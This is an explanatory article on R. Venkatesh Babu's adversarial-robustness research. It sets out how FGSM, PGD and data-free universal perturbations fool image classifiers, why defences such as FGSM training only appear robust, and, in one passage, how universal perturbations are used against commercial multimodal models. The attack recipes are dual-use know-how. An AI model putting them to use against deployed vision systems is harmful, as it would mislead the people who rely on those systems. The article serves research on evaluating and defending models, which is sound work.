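# R. Venkatesh Babu's robustness research and what it implies for the reliability of deep vision models

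## Babu's robustness research and his public warnings

R. Venkatesh Babu is a computer vision researcher and professor at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, where he heads the Vision and AI Lab. He earned his doctorate at IISc in 2003 and joined its faculty in August 2010 after several industry jobs, including one at Yahoo! Labs, according to his *Expert Profile View* page at the Indian National Academy of Engineering.

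A deep vision network turns the pixels of an image into an output, such as the label "stop sign", through many layers of arithmetic. Training on large sets of labelled images adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers that govern this arithmetic. Such networks can be very accurate on ordinary photographs. Robustness research studies what happens when someone deliberately alters the photograph. Before Babu took up the subject, other researchers had established that an alteration too faint for a person to notice can change the label completely.

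*Fast Feature Fool* (2017) is the earliest robustness paper on the Vision & AI Lab's publication list. It presents a way to compute one fixed perturbation that fools a network on most images, without using any of the network's training data. Papers on defences follow from 2018, and from 2020 many are about how to reduce the computation that defences need or test them more rigorously. The main series ends in 2023. One more paper on robust training appeared in October 2024, but the lab's other papers from 2024 to 2026 are mostly about image generation, 3D vision and bias. Babu did much of the robustness work with two doctoral students. Konda Reddy Mopuri worked mainly on attacks, and Sravanti Addepalli worked mainly on defences. According to the lab's members page, Mopuri now teaches at IIT Hyderabad and Addepalli works at Google DeepMind.

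Babu also builds the kind of system he attacks. His group published papers on tracking objects in video, counting people in crowds and spotting unusual movements in surveillance footage, both before and alongside its robustness work.

### How a small change fools a network

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image that alters a model's output but that people hardly notice. *FDA*, an IISc research note on an attack that Babu's lab published in 2019, gives a typical example in which a network labels a photograph of a hummingbird as a gibbon after the attacker adds faint noise.

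The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation bound. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers often set the bound at 8, written as 8/255, or about 3% of the range. Without a bound, the attack would be pointless, because anyone can change an image's label by painting over the image.

A toy model with four pixels can show the mechanism. It multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds the results. If the sum is above zero, the model outputs "stop", and otherwise it outputs "yield". The attacker may change each pixel's value by at most 8.

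| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Altered value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 120 | 112 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 100 | 108 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 60 | 52 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 80 | 88 |
| Score | | 10 (stop) | −1.2 (yield) |

The attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full 8. All four changes lower the score, by a total of 8 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 11.2, which flips the label.

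The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this recipe to a real network:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and x* the altered image. L is the loss, which is large when the output is far from the correct label and which ordinary training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. In the toy model, the loss rises as the score falls, so the signs are minus, plus, minus, plus, which match the changes in the table.

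This also helps to explain why ordinary camera noise of the same size usually does no harm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Suppose a linear model gives them all weights of equal size. An attacker can choose the sign of each change so that all of them move the score in the same direction. When the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of their number, which is about 388. The attacker's perturbation therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise with the same bound. Deep networks are not linear, but for changes as small as 8/255 they often behave enough like linear models for a single-step attack to work.

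Often is not always, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is the more careful version. It takes many small steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh after each one:

x(t+1) = P[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

P is the projection. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, P moves it back to the limit, and it also keeps every value between 0 and 255. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss for the first 3 units and lowers it after that. FGSM moves the pixel the full 8 units and overshoots. PGD with steps of 1 reaches 3 and stays close to it, because the sign of the gradient changes there. On the toy model the signs never change, so the two attacks end at the same point.

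Both formulas need the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attack that uses full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack. A black-box attack doesn't require that knowledge. The attacker usually computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then tries it on the target. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, listed under *Invited Speakers* by CVIP, an Indian conference on computer vision and image processing, Babu wrote that a perturbation computed on one model can fool another with a different architecture, or one trained on a separate set of images. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives a company less protection than one might expect.

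Attacks can also corrupt a network's internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a label. Many applications use these features for other tasks, such as writing captions. According to the IISc note, Aditya Ganeshan, B. S. Vivek and Babu found that earlier attacks changed the label but left useful information in the features for a captioning program to extract. Their own attack corrupted the features, and it spoiled captions and artistic style transfer even though the attacker knew nothing about either task. A product that uses a standard network's features may therefore have the same weakness, but this is an inference, and the note does not report tests on products.

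### Training against attacks, and what it costs

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial images made during training. In mathematical form it is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation δ within the bound, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the loss is low even under that perturbation. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network in reasonable time, so practitioners approximate the solution with an attack. Training is single-step with FGSM and multi-step with PGD.

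The same approximation affects testing. Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy under a stated attack with a stated limit on perturbation size, and a better attack may find perturbations that the first one missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy in the true worst case. The gap between the two depends on the attack, and some defences make weak attacks fail without removing the perturbations that fool the model.

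Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because generating each attack requires extra passes through the network. An ordinary training step needs one forward pass, to compute the output and the loss, and one backward pass, to compute how the loss depends on the weights. An attack with k steps needs the gradient at k successive versions of the image, and each gradient takes its own forward and backward pass. The weight update then needs another pair of passes on the finished adversarial image. Each training step therefore takes k + 1 pairs of passes, which is two for FGSM and eleven for PGD with ten steps. With ten-step PGD, a training run that would ordinarily take one day takes roughly eleven.

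In the abstract of a TrustML talk, *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, Addepalli wrote that the leading defences of the time used ten-step attacks, which made them computationally infeasible for large datasets. In much of its later work, the lab has tried to achieve the same protection with one-step attacks.

### What Babu has said in public

Babu gave his strongest warning in the 2018 abstract, where he wrote that adversarial noise "poses a severe threat for deploying ML based systems in the real world". He singled out applications that involve safety and privacy, such as autonomous driving and access control, and called it essential to develop models that withstand attacks. He also worried that such perturbations challenge researchers' understanding of the models themselves.

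That second point is the main one in IISc's *From Expert to Amateur*, a research note on the lab's data-free attacks, dated 27 September 2018 on the department's news page (IISc, 2018). The note describes a simple way to craft one universal perturbation for any computer vision task. The researchers conclude that people need to understand neural networks better before relying on them for critical decisions, such as those in autonomous driving. This claim is more modest than the one about a severe threat, and the research supports it more directly. If a single faint pattern can disrupt a network on most images, whatever its task, then high accuracy on ordinary images reveals little about how the network reaches its answers.

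Newspapers soon covered the subject. The Vision & AI Lab's *Press Coverage* lists an Economic Times story of 5 October 2018, headlined "Artificial Intelligence-driven machines can be fooled, warn IISc researchers", and a Deccan Herald story of 6 February 2020 that quotes Babu at some length.

The second story quotes Babu defining an adversarial attack as "computer-generated noise that can manipulate pictures". He gives a military example, in which somebody might have satellite imagery of an enemy airfield that "your deep learning model may interpret incorrectly", and describes the lab's approach as a "build-and-attack method" for working towards a more robust system. The reporter paraphrases him as comparing this approach to writing computer viruses to test antivirus software, and as saying that India lagged behind other countries. According to the story, India accounted for fewer than 20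 of about 1,000 publications on adversarial attacks worldwide, against about 30% for China. The most alarming passage, which says that the systems autonomous vehicles use to read street signs are "easily compromisable" and that accidents can result, is in the reporter's own words and is not attributed to Babu.

The headline of that story, as the lab lists it, describes the scientists as developing a method to protect image recognition systems. Babu's quoted claim is weaker, since he speaks only of working towards one. The systems the team had defeated by then were the lab's own, or "in-house", as the reporter put it.

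IISc's *Where Deep Networks fail, and how we can save*, a note about work the lab presented at NeurIPS 2020, also uses road signs as an example. It warns that an attacker could potentially make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a yield sign, or a speed limit of 35 as 85, with disastrous consequences. The note refers to Babu and his three co-authors in the third person, so the warning is the institute's and not a quotation from him. The note also raises the question of how to estimate a model's worst-case performance before anyone deploys it in a critical application, which is closer to the lab's work that year. For this, the lab's paper proposed a stronger attack for testing defences.

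These warnings are about what could happen, and none describes an actual case in which a car misread a sign in traffic or a doctored satellite image misled an analyst. The examples also differ in how closely they match the attacks defined above. FGSM and PGD change the pixel values of a digital image, so the attacker needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. It is easy to imagine an attacker getting that access to a satellite image that passes through several computers before analysis. To fool a passing car, however, an attacker has to alter the sign itself, and the alteration has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Results at a bound of 8/255 do not show whether that works, so the road-sign warning needs separate evidence.

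Babu's other talks on the subject are calmer in tone. The undated abstract of *Vulnerability of Deep Networks*, on MALL Lab's *Talk Details*, describes deep networks as performing at human level on many tasks but vulnerable to small structured noise, and lists ways to craft such noise among the talk's topics. As of 11 December 2023, six years after the lab's first attack paper, he was still calling deep networks "easily fooled" in IIT Madras' *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2023). But that talk was about training robust models efficiently, and he attributed the growing interest in robustness to the growing number of sensitive applications.

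Since then he has mostly spoken about other subjects. *Balancing Act* (2024), a departmental note from IISc, presents his group's method for reducing demographic bias in the faces that image generators produce, and his abstract *Towards Fair and Controllable Generative Models* addresses the same concern. He takes no position on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation in any of these statements. His published work comes closest in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models that he co-authored. It concludes that safety training is fragile when it relies on a single signal.

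## Universal perturbations made without training data

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation saves the attacker that work, because one pattern fools the classifier on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that such patterns exist for the leading image classifiers of the time.

Their method goes through a set of the network's training images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the method finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern and cuts the result back to the perturbation bound. It repeats this until the pattern changes the labels of a chosen share of the images. The researchers used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and a bound of 10/255. On 50,000 other ImageNet photographs,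 the fooling rate (the share of predicted labels that change) ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks.

The method depends heavily on those training images. With only 500 of them, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet, one of the six networks, dropped to somewhat more than 30%. The images also have to come from the right collection. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017) ran the method on photographs of scenes from another collection, and the resulting pattern changed only 28.2% of GoogLeNet's labels on ImageNet. Their paper removes most of the serious disadvantage that an attacker would seem to face without a company's training images.

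### How to turn noise into an attack

Without images, an attacker can't test whether a label has changed, so the attack needs a different target. Mopuri and Garg chose the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They looked for a faint pattern that makes every layer respond as strongly as possible. Once the pattern lies on top of a real image, this spurious response should drown out the useful one. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, refined the method under the name GD-UAP. Both versions follow the same steps:

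1. Fill an array the size of an image with random values between −10 and 10.
2. Feed the array to a trained network whose weights stay frozen, and record the activations at its convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns such as edges.
3. Compute a loss that falls as the activations grow, and its gradient with respect to each value in the array.
4. Move the values in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip any that leave the range from −10 to 10.
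5. From time to time, halve all the values to make room for further changes. Then return to step 2.

The loss in GD-UAP is

Loss = −log( ‖l₁(δ)‖ × ‖l₂(δ)‖ × … × ‖l_K(δ)‖ )

Here δ is the array, l₁(δ) to l_K(δ) are the activations it causes at the K layers, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Fast Feature Fool used the mean activation of each layer instead of the norm.

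Both teams found that a product gave stronger perturbations than a sum. Suppose one pattern produces norms of 4 and 4 at two layers, and another produces 7 and 1. The sums are equal, but the products are 16 and 7, so the pattern that disturbs the layers more evenly has the lower loss. The product also favours increases at weakly disturbed layers. Starting from 7 and 1, adding 1 at the weaker layer doubles the product to 14, while adding 1 at the stronger layer raises it only to 8. The logarithm avoids extreme values in the computation.

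Step 5 halves the values because once a value reaches 10, clipping cancels every update that would raise it. Halving keeps the pattern and lets those updates take effect again. Fast Feature Fool halved the values every 300 steps, whereas GD-UAP halves them only once the share of values at the limits has almost stopped growing.

While GD-UAP computes the pattern, the network receives only values between −10 and 10. In an attack, the pattern is added to a real image with values from 0 to 255, whose much stronger signal can swamp it. A variant of GD-UAP therefore adds the pattern to random noise during the computation. The noise has the same mean as the training images and nearly all its values between 0 and 255. The attacker has to know the mean and range of the pixel values, but still needs no training image.

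GD-UAP is not strictly data-free, because it tests the pattern on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated collection to decide when to stop. This matters little, since the photographs never enter the loss and anyone could gather as many. The need for the network's weights is a more important limitation. Given the weights, the computation is quick. On GoogLeNet, Fast Feature Fool took about two minutes on one graphics processor, compared with nearly four hours for the 2016 method.

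### What the attacks achieved

The table gives white-box fooling rates in per cent on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, at a bound of 10/255. The last column is for the 2016 method with 10,000 training images.

| Network | Random noise | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, no prior knowledge | GD-UAP, pixel mean and range known | 2016 method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 80.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 93.3 |
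| VGG-F | 12.6 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 91.9 | 93.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 78.9 |
| VGG-16 | 8.6 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 8.4 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 64.7 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0 | – | 29.8 | 37.3 | 84.0 |

Given the pixel mean and range, GD-UAP achieved an average fooling rate of 69.24%. When the researchers computed the pattern on one of the six networks and tried it on another, the average was 45.13%. This was an easy black-box test because all six networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Mopuri and colleagues call the rates "alarmingly significant" for an attack that uses no data.

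The rates behind this average range from about 92% on VGG-F to 37.3% on ResNet-152, the deepest of the six networks. ResNet-152 is also vulnerable to such attacks, but GD-UAP was bad at finding the weakness. Even a pattern computed on VGG-F fooled ResNet-152 more often than the one computed on ResNet-152 itself, at 40.7% of images, and the 2016 method reached 84.0%. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, later reached 85.65% at the same bound without training images. Their method cuts pieces out of the unfinished pattern, enlarges them and uses them in place of photographs.

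Lee and colleagues summarise two other methods that Babu's group tried in 2018. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* used class impressions (synthetic images derived from a network's outputs) to train a second network that generates universal perturbations. NAG ("network for adversary generation") also trained a generator, but it needed real training data.

Since GD-UAP's loss doesn't involve labels, the same procedure works on networks for tasks other than image classification, such as FCN-Alex, which assigns a category to every pixel. The usual score for this task, mean intersection over union, measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. GD-UAP cut FCN-Alex's score from 46.2 to 10.4, while random noise cut it only to 45.7. The score of DL-RN101, a larger network for the same task, fell less, from 74.9 to 58.7.

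The researchers also tested GD-UAP on Monodepth-ResNet50, a network that estimates depth from a single photograph, using street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. On clean images, the network's estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 82.9% of pixels. Random noise barely changed that figure (82.7%), but GD-UAP reduced it to 46.0%. That is worse than ignoring the photograph and always predicting the average depth of the training set, which scores 63.8%.

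### Can a filter remove the pattern?

A faint pattern might not survive blurring or compression. Mopuri and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet, using the version of GD-UAP that is given the pixel mean and range. All figures are percentages.

| Filter applied before classification | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.7 | 71.4 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 67.5 | 51.2 |
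| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 64.2 | 41.8 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.1 | 35.6 |
| Median smoothing | 51.8 | 47.0 |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.3 | 21.5 |

Bilateral smoothing, which blurs an image but tries to preserve its edges, did the most to stop the attack, but it also lowered clean accuracy by more than 9 percentage points. Across all six networks, it removed between 9.7% and 18.2% of the original accuracy and left fooling rates of 21.5% to 35.8%. The researchers call such a loss of accuracy "unacceptable" and conclude that filters are a poor defence.

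I would be a little less dismissive of mild JPEG compression, which lowered the fooling rate by 20 points and accuracy by about 2 points.

Retraining the network on filtered images might also recover some of the lost accuracy. But the attack was not designed to get past the filters, and an attacker who expects a filter could look for a pattern that survives it.

The team also tested a defence built for universal perturbations, a second network that repairs images before classification. It cut the fooling rate of the 2016 method from 78.5% to 21.4%, but GD-UAP still reached 46.6%. The repair network had been trained only on perturbations from the 2016 method, so it did not fully protect against a new kind.

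### Are learned features fragile?

Mopuri and colleagues attribute their results to instability in the features that networks learn. On VGG-16, they measured how far the pattern shifts the activations at each layer, relative to their normal size. The shift grew from layer to layer because each layer works on the disturbed output of the one before. At the input to the final classification layer, it reached 87% of the normal size with no prior knowledge, 114% with the pixel mean and range known, and 317% when the researchers also used training images. The fooling rates rose in the same order, from 45.5% to 63.1% to 77.8%.

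This leaves open why a pattern optimised on its own should work on top of a photograph. If the network were locally linear, its response to the two together would be the sum of its responses to each:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f(δ), and therefore ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≈ ‖f(δ)‖

Here f is the output of the last convolutional layer and x is the photograph. The researchers checked the second relation on VGG-16 and found that it does not hold, because the two sides differ in size, but that the two sides are strongly correlated during the optimisation. Increasing the response to the pattern alone, which requires no photograph, therefore tends to increase the disturbance on real photographs too. This result comes from one network and does not guarantee that the method will work on others.

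In its 2019 work on the Feature Disruptive Attack, the lab found that ordinary attacks left usable information in the features, so a changed label is weak evidence that the features have collapsed. The evidence that features are fragile comes from the measured shifts in VGG-16 and from the 2019 attack itself, which disrupted the features when it targeted them directly.

A related limitation is that the fooling rate counts changed labels, not errors. GoogLeNet mislabels about 30% of clean ImageNet photographs, and changing one wrong label to another adds no error. Still, at a fooling rate of 71.4%, only 28.6% of labels stay the same, so accuracy under attack can't exceed 28.6% unless the pattern corrects some mistakes. The corresponding ceiling for ResNet-152 is 62.7%, which is much less alarming.

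*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) provides better evidence that the weakness lies in the features. It compares eight networks on ImageNet and again after fine-tuning, or further training, on another dataset. The networks that lost the most accuracy to universal perturbations before fine-tuning also tended to lose the most afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.88. For perturbations computed separately for each image, the correlation was only 0.12. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that universal perturbations exploit something that fine-tuning leaves largely in place.

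### Transformers and vision-language models

All the networks in the 2017 and 2018 experiments were convolutional, and most are now obsolete. Newer models remain vulnerable to universal perturbations, but the data-free methods work on only some of them.

Age alone does not explain the difference, because Lee and colleagues reached a fooling rate of 86.57% on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022, but 9.54% on DeiT3, a vision transformer from the same year. The lower rate is about what random noise achieved on the older networks. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. The researchers suggest that their method works poorly on transformers because its predecessors targeted convolutional networks, and that universal attacks in general transfer poorly to transformers. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual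 Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), a study of attacks on a 3D vision model, also notes this limit for perturbations designed around convolutional networks.

Çağatan and colleagues tested both of the lab's attacks on transformers and got more mixed results. The table gives accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a more successful attack. DINO and MoCo are methods of training without labels, and "ViT-B" marks the larger transformers.

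| Model | Clean | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, no prior knowledge | 2016 method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 40.7 | 26.6 | 15.2 |
| DINO, ViT | 77.0 | 76.7 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 78.0 | 77.5 | 43.5 | 8.5 |
| MoCo, ViT | 73.2 | 72.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| MoCo, ViT-B | 76.7 | 76.3 | 53.1 | 2.2 |

Fast Feature Fool had almost no effect on the transformers, whereas GD-UAP reduced the accuracy of the two smaller ones to almost zero. The 2016 method, which uses training images, reduced the accuracy of all four to below 9%. Universal perturbations therefore exist for these transformers, and the difficulty is finding them without data. Fast Feature Fool may have failed because its optimisation did not work well. The team had to alter the attack's loss because transformer activations can be negative, and on both DINO transformers three variants of the attack gave identical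 accuracies to two decimal places. These figures compare models within one study, whose set-up differs from that of the 2018 experiments.

Many current systems use a CLIP-type encoder, which learns from image-caption pairs to represent images and text in a common form. Vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, often build on one. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tried ready-made GD-UAP patterns on nine CLIP-type encoders at a bound of 12/255. The better variant removed an average of 40.7% of the encoders' clean accuracy across eight datasets, but only 24.3% on ImageNet. On four vision-language models, GD-UAP cut scores for captions and answers by 3.6% to 25.2%. The attack dates from 2018, before these models existed, and still does some damage to them, though far less than it did to VGG-F.

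Huang and colleagues' own attack, X-Transfer, lowered accuracy much more. It draws on up to 64 public CLIP-type encoders and concentrates at each step on those that the current pattern fools least. The largest version removed 75.6% of accuracy on average and 63.4% on ImageNet, although none of the tested encoders was among the 64. On vision-language models, the loss ranged from 4.0% in one test to 67.3% in another. X-Transfer is not data-free, since it uses ImageNet photographs, but the choice of image collection made little difference. This supports the early claim by Babu's lab that keeping training data secret offers little protection. Using more encoders made the attack stronger. The need for weights is therefore less of an obstacle, because an attacker can download the weights of many similar models.

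*LAMP* (2026) extends universal attacks to models that take several images at once, where an attacker may be able to alter only some of them. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, attacked commercial models whose weights are secret. They sought a single pattern that would make a model describe any image as if it showed a target chosen by the attacker, such as a cat, which is a more ambitious aim than changing the output. On images not used to compute the pattern, their success rate was 23.7 percentage points above the strongest earlier universal attack for GPT-4o and 19.9 points above it for Gemini 2.0. The attack needs a small set of images and several public encoders, and the researchers give 16/255 as an example of the bound, which allows a more visible change than the lab's 10/255. Both commercial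 models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for their successors.

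## Defences that only appear robust

Adversarial training with FGSM takes little computation, and the wrong test can make it look like the best defence. In *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained the same network in five ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked each version with FGSM and seven-step PGD at a bound of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the time for one epoch, or pass through the training images. TRADES is a multi-step method that also discourages abrupt changes in the output between nearby images. Vivek and Babu propose dropout scheduling as the remedy.

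| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 94.75 | 28.16 | 0.03 | 104 |
| FGSM | 94.04 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 159 |
| PGD | 85.70 | 53.96 | 47.23 | 820 |
| TRADES | 87.20 | 56.34 | 50.03 | 1,558 |
| Dropout scheduling | 82.01 | 51.99 | 45.66 | 187 |

The FGSM-trained model classified more images correctly under FGSM than without any attack, so the perturbations were helping it. Under PGD, it classified only 9 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Anyone who tested only with FGSM would have ranked this defence first, by more than 40 percentage points.

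### Why the gradient stops working

FGSM's one long step does damage only if the loss is high where the step ends, and FGSM training adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point. The training is meant to do this by making the output correct everywhere within the bound. But it can also lower the loss there by making the loss surface curve sharply close to the image, so that the gradient no longer leads to a damaging perturbation. This effect, called gradient masking, doesn't remove the damaging perturbations, and PGD can find them with its smaller steps.

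In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) tracked how much attacks raised a model's loss during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. After 4,000 training steps, FGSM and PGD attacks with a perturbation size of 8/255 raised the loss by similar amounts, but after 60,000 steps the PGD attack raised it far more. Plots of the loss around an image show a sharp bend only at the later stage. With PGD training, the bend appears at neither stage.

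The dropout paper tracks the same failure with a single number, the loss ratio:

R = (loss on adversarial images) / (loss on the same images before the attack)

If the loss on clean images is 0.2 and the attack raises it to 0.6, R is 3 and the attack works. If the attack instead lowers it to 0.15, R is 0.75. An R below 1 means the perturbations make the images easier for the model, so training continues without useful adversarial images.

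In FGSM training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, R rose at first and then dropped below 1 after about 2,000 training steps, whereas in PGD training it rose and levelled off. Vivek and Babu attribute the drop to overfitting. To check this, they used a separate, normally trained network to make a fixed set of adversarial images. The model's loss on this set began to rise when R began to fall, which suggests that the model was getting worse at handling perturbations that were not generated from the model itself.

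Later researchers call the sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded it in much finer detail during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. A second run with more frequent measurements showed that the collapse took only 75 batches, while clean accuracy kept rising. Even a multi-step attack can fail to reveal the collapse if it is weak enough. Under three-step PGD, measured accuracy rose to 86%.

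Pan instead attributes the collapse to drift in the weights, not to the model fitting its training attack better. The weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training does not correct them. During training, Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust through the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. This is more direct evidence about the cause than the loss curves from 2020, although it comes from one type of network on one dataset. In both accounts, the training attack stops producing harmful perturbations, and the training loss does not reveal the collapse.

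### Dropout after every layer

Dropout, a standard protection against overfitting, switches off a random share of a layer's outputs at each training step. Designers usually place it only after the fully connected layers near the end of a network. Vivek and Babu found that dropout there did little for robustness, so they put it after every non-linear layer. On CIFAR-10, the share starts at 50% and falls linearly, reaching zero halfway through training. The high initial rate prevents overfitting while the weights are changing fastest, and lowering it avoids underfitting.

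Under PGD attack, the model trained with dropout scheduling came within 1.6 points of the PGD-trained model's accuracy, and training it took less than a quarter of the time. Its accuracy on clean images was 3.7 points below the PGD-trained model's and 12 points below the FGSM-trained model's. Training with seven-step PGD took 7.9 times as long as normal training, close to the factor of eight expected from the number of passes. FGSM training took only 1.5 times as long as normal training because it replaces part of each batch with adversarial images, whereas dropout scheduling replaces the whole batch.

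Vivek and Babu then ran four sanity tests from an existing checklist for evaluating defences:

1. Multi-step attacks should do more damage than single-step attacks.
2. White-box attacks should do more damage than black-box attacks.
3. An attack without a bound should succeed on every image.
4. A larger bound should give a higher success rate.

The dropout model passed all four checks. PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, and black-box attacks left accuracy at about 78% to 80%. With a large enough bound, PGD reduced accuracy to zero. Adding more PGD steps lowered accuracy slightly at first and then made little difference.

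These tests compare attacks whose order of strength is known in advance. When the results contradict that order, one of the attacks must be failing. FGSM perturbations computed on VGG-11, a different network, cut the FGSM-trained model's accuracy to 78.70%, while white-box FGSM, which uses full knowledge of the model, left it at 98.54%. Extra knowledge can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, so the white-box attack was missing perturbations that fool the model. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a stronger attack may still find perturbations that PGD overlooks.

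### Gray-box Adversarial Training and its missing test

Two years earlier, the lab had reported a much higher score for another defence. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) argued that the usual test was too easy because it computed perturbations only on the finished model. They saved checkpoints (copies of the model) throughout training, computed FGSM perturbations on each one, and tested them all on the finished model. Perturbations from early checkpoints did the most damage, presumably because the gradients were still informative then. Their metric, worst-case accuracy, is the finished model's lowest accuracy against any checkpoint's perturbations.

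They concluded that single-step training does not make models robust but leads them to "generate weaker adversaries". The later work on loss ratios and catastrophic overfitting supports this conclusion.

The proposed defence is less convincing. It saves a checkpoint each time the training loss falls by 0.2, until the loss drops below 0.5. It trains the model on perturbations from these checkpoints and from the model's current state. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, worst-case accuracy was 79.28%, compared with 56.09% for ordinary FGSM training.

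Every attack in the paper is FGSM or a single-step variant of it. The researchers did not test their defence with PGD, although they cite earlier findings that FGSM-trained models fail against multi-step attacks. The 79.28% result therefore does not meet the standard of the 2020 dropout paper, whose first sanity test requires a multi-step attack.

The results also fail the fourth test. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the defended model's measured worst-case accuracy rose from 65.43% at 8/255 to 67.41% at 16/255. True worst-case accuracy can't rise with the bound, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16 may also change it by only 8. FGSM therefore missed damaging perturbations at least at 16/255.

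The metric also appears to have greatly overestimated the robustness of other defences. Ordinary FGSM training scored 56.09%, but PGD later reduced an FGSM-trained model's accuracy to 0.09%. Ensemble Adversarial Training, which uses perturbations from several separately trained networks, scored 54% to 56%, but in the regularizer paper Vivek and Babu measured 0.85% to 7.11% for it under 20-step PGD. The papers used different network architectures, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of about 50 points. Gray-box Adversarial Training may be more robust than these defences because its perturbations are more varied, but 79.28% is not a credible estimate of its robustness.

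An IISc thesis, *Towards Learning Adversarially Robust Deep Learning Models*, presents Gray-box Adversarial Training, the regularizers, and dropout scheduling as one line of work. Its abstract attributes the "pseudo robustness" of single-step training to limitations in the evaluation procedure. The same criticism applies to the gray-box result.

### A stronger attack for testing defences

*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli et al., 2020), which Babu wrote with three colleagues, addresses a weakness in the PGD attack. PGD's first steps can move an image towards a class whose boundary is not the nearest. Suppose an image of a cat lies close to the boundary with "dog" but the initial gradient points towards "deer". PGD may then stop short of the "deer" boundary, and the image is wrongly counted as safe. Attacking each incorrect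 class in turn would solve this, but the computation required grows with the number of classes.

Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack instead maximises

L = max over j ≠ y of p_j(x*) − p_y(x*) + λ · ‖p(x*) − p(x)‖²

Here x is the original image, x* the altered one, y the correct class, and p the list of the model's class probabilities. The first two terms form the margin, which is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. If the correct class is "cat" and the model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, the margin is −0.3. The attack succeeds once the margin is above zero.

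The last term guides the early steps. It grows as the probabilities move away from those for the clean image, and its gradient gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed most. It also smooths the loss surface, which helps against gradient masking. The weight λ starts at 50 and falls to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, after which the attack optimises only the margin.

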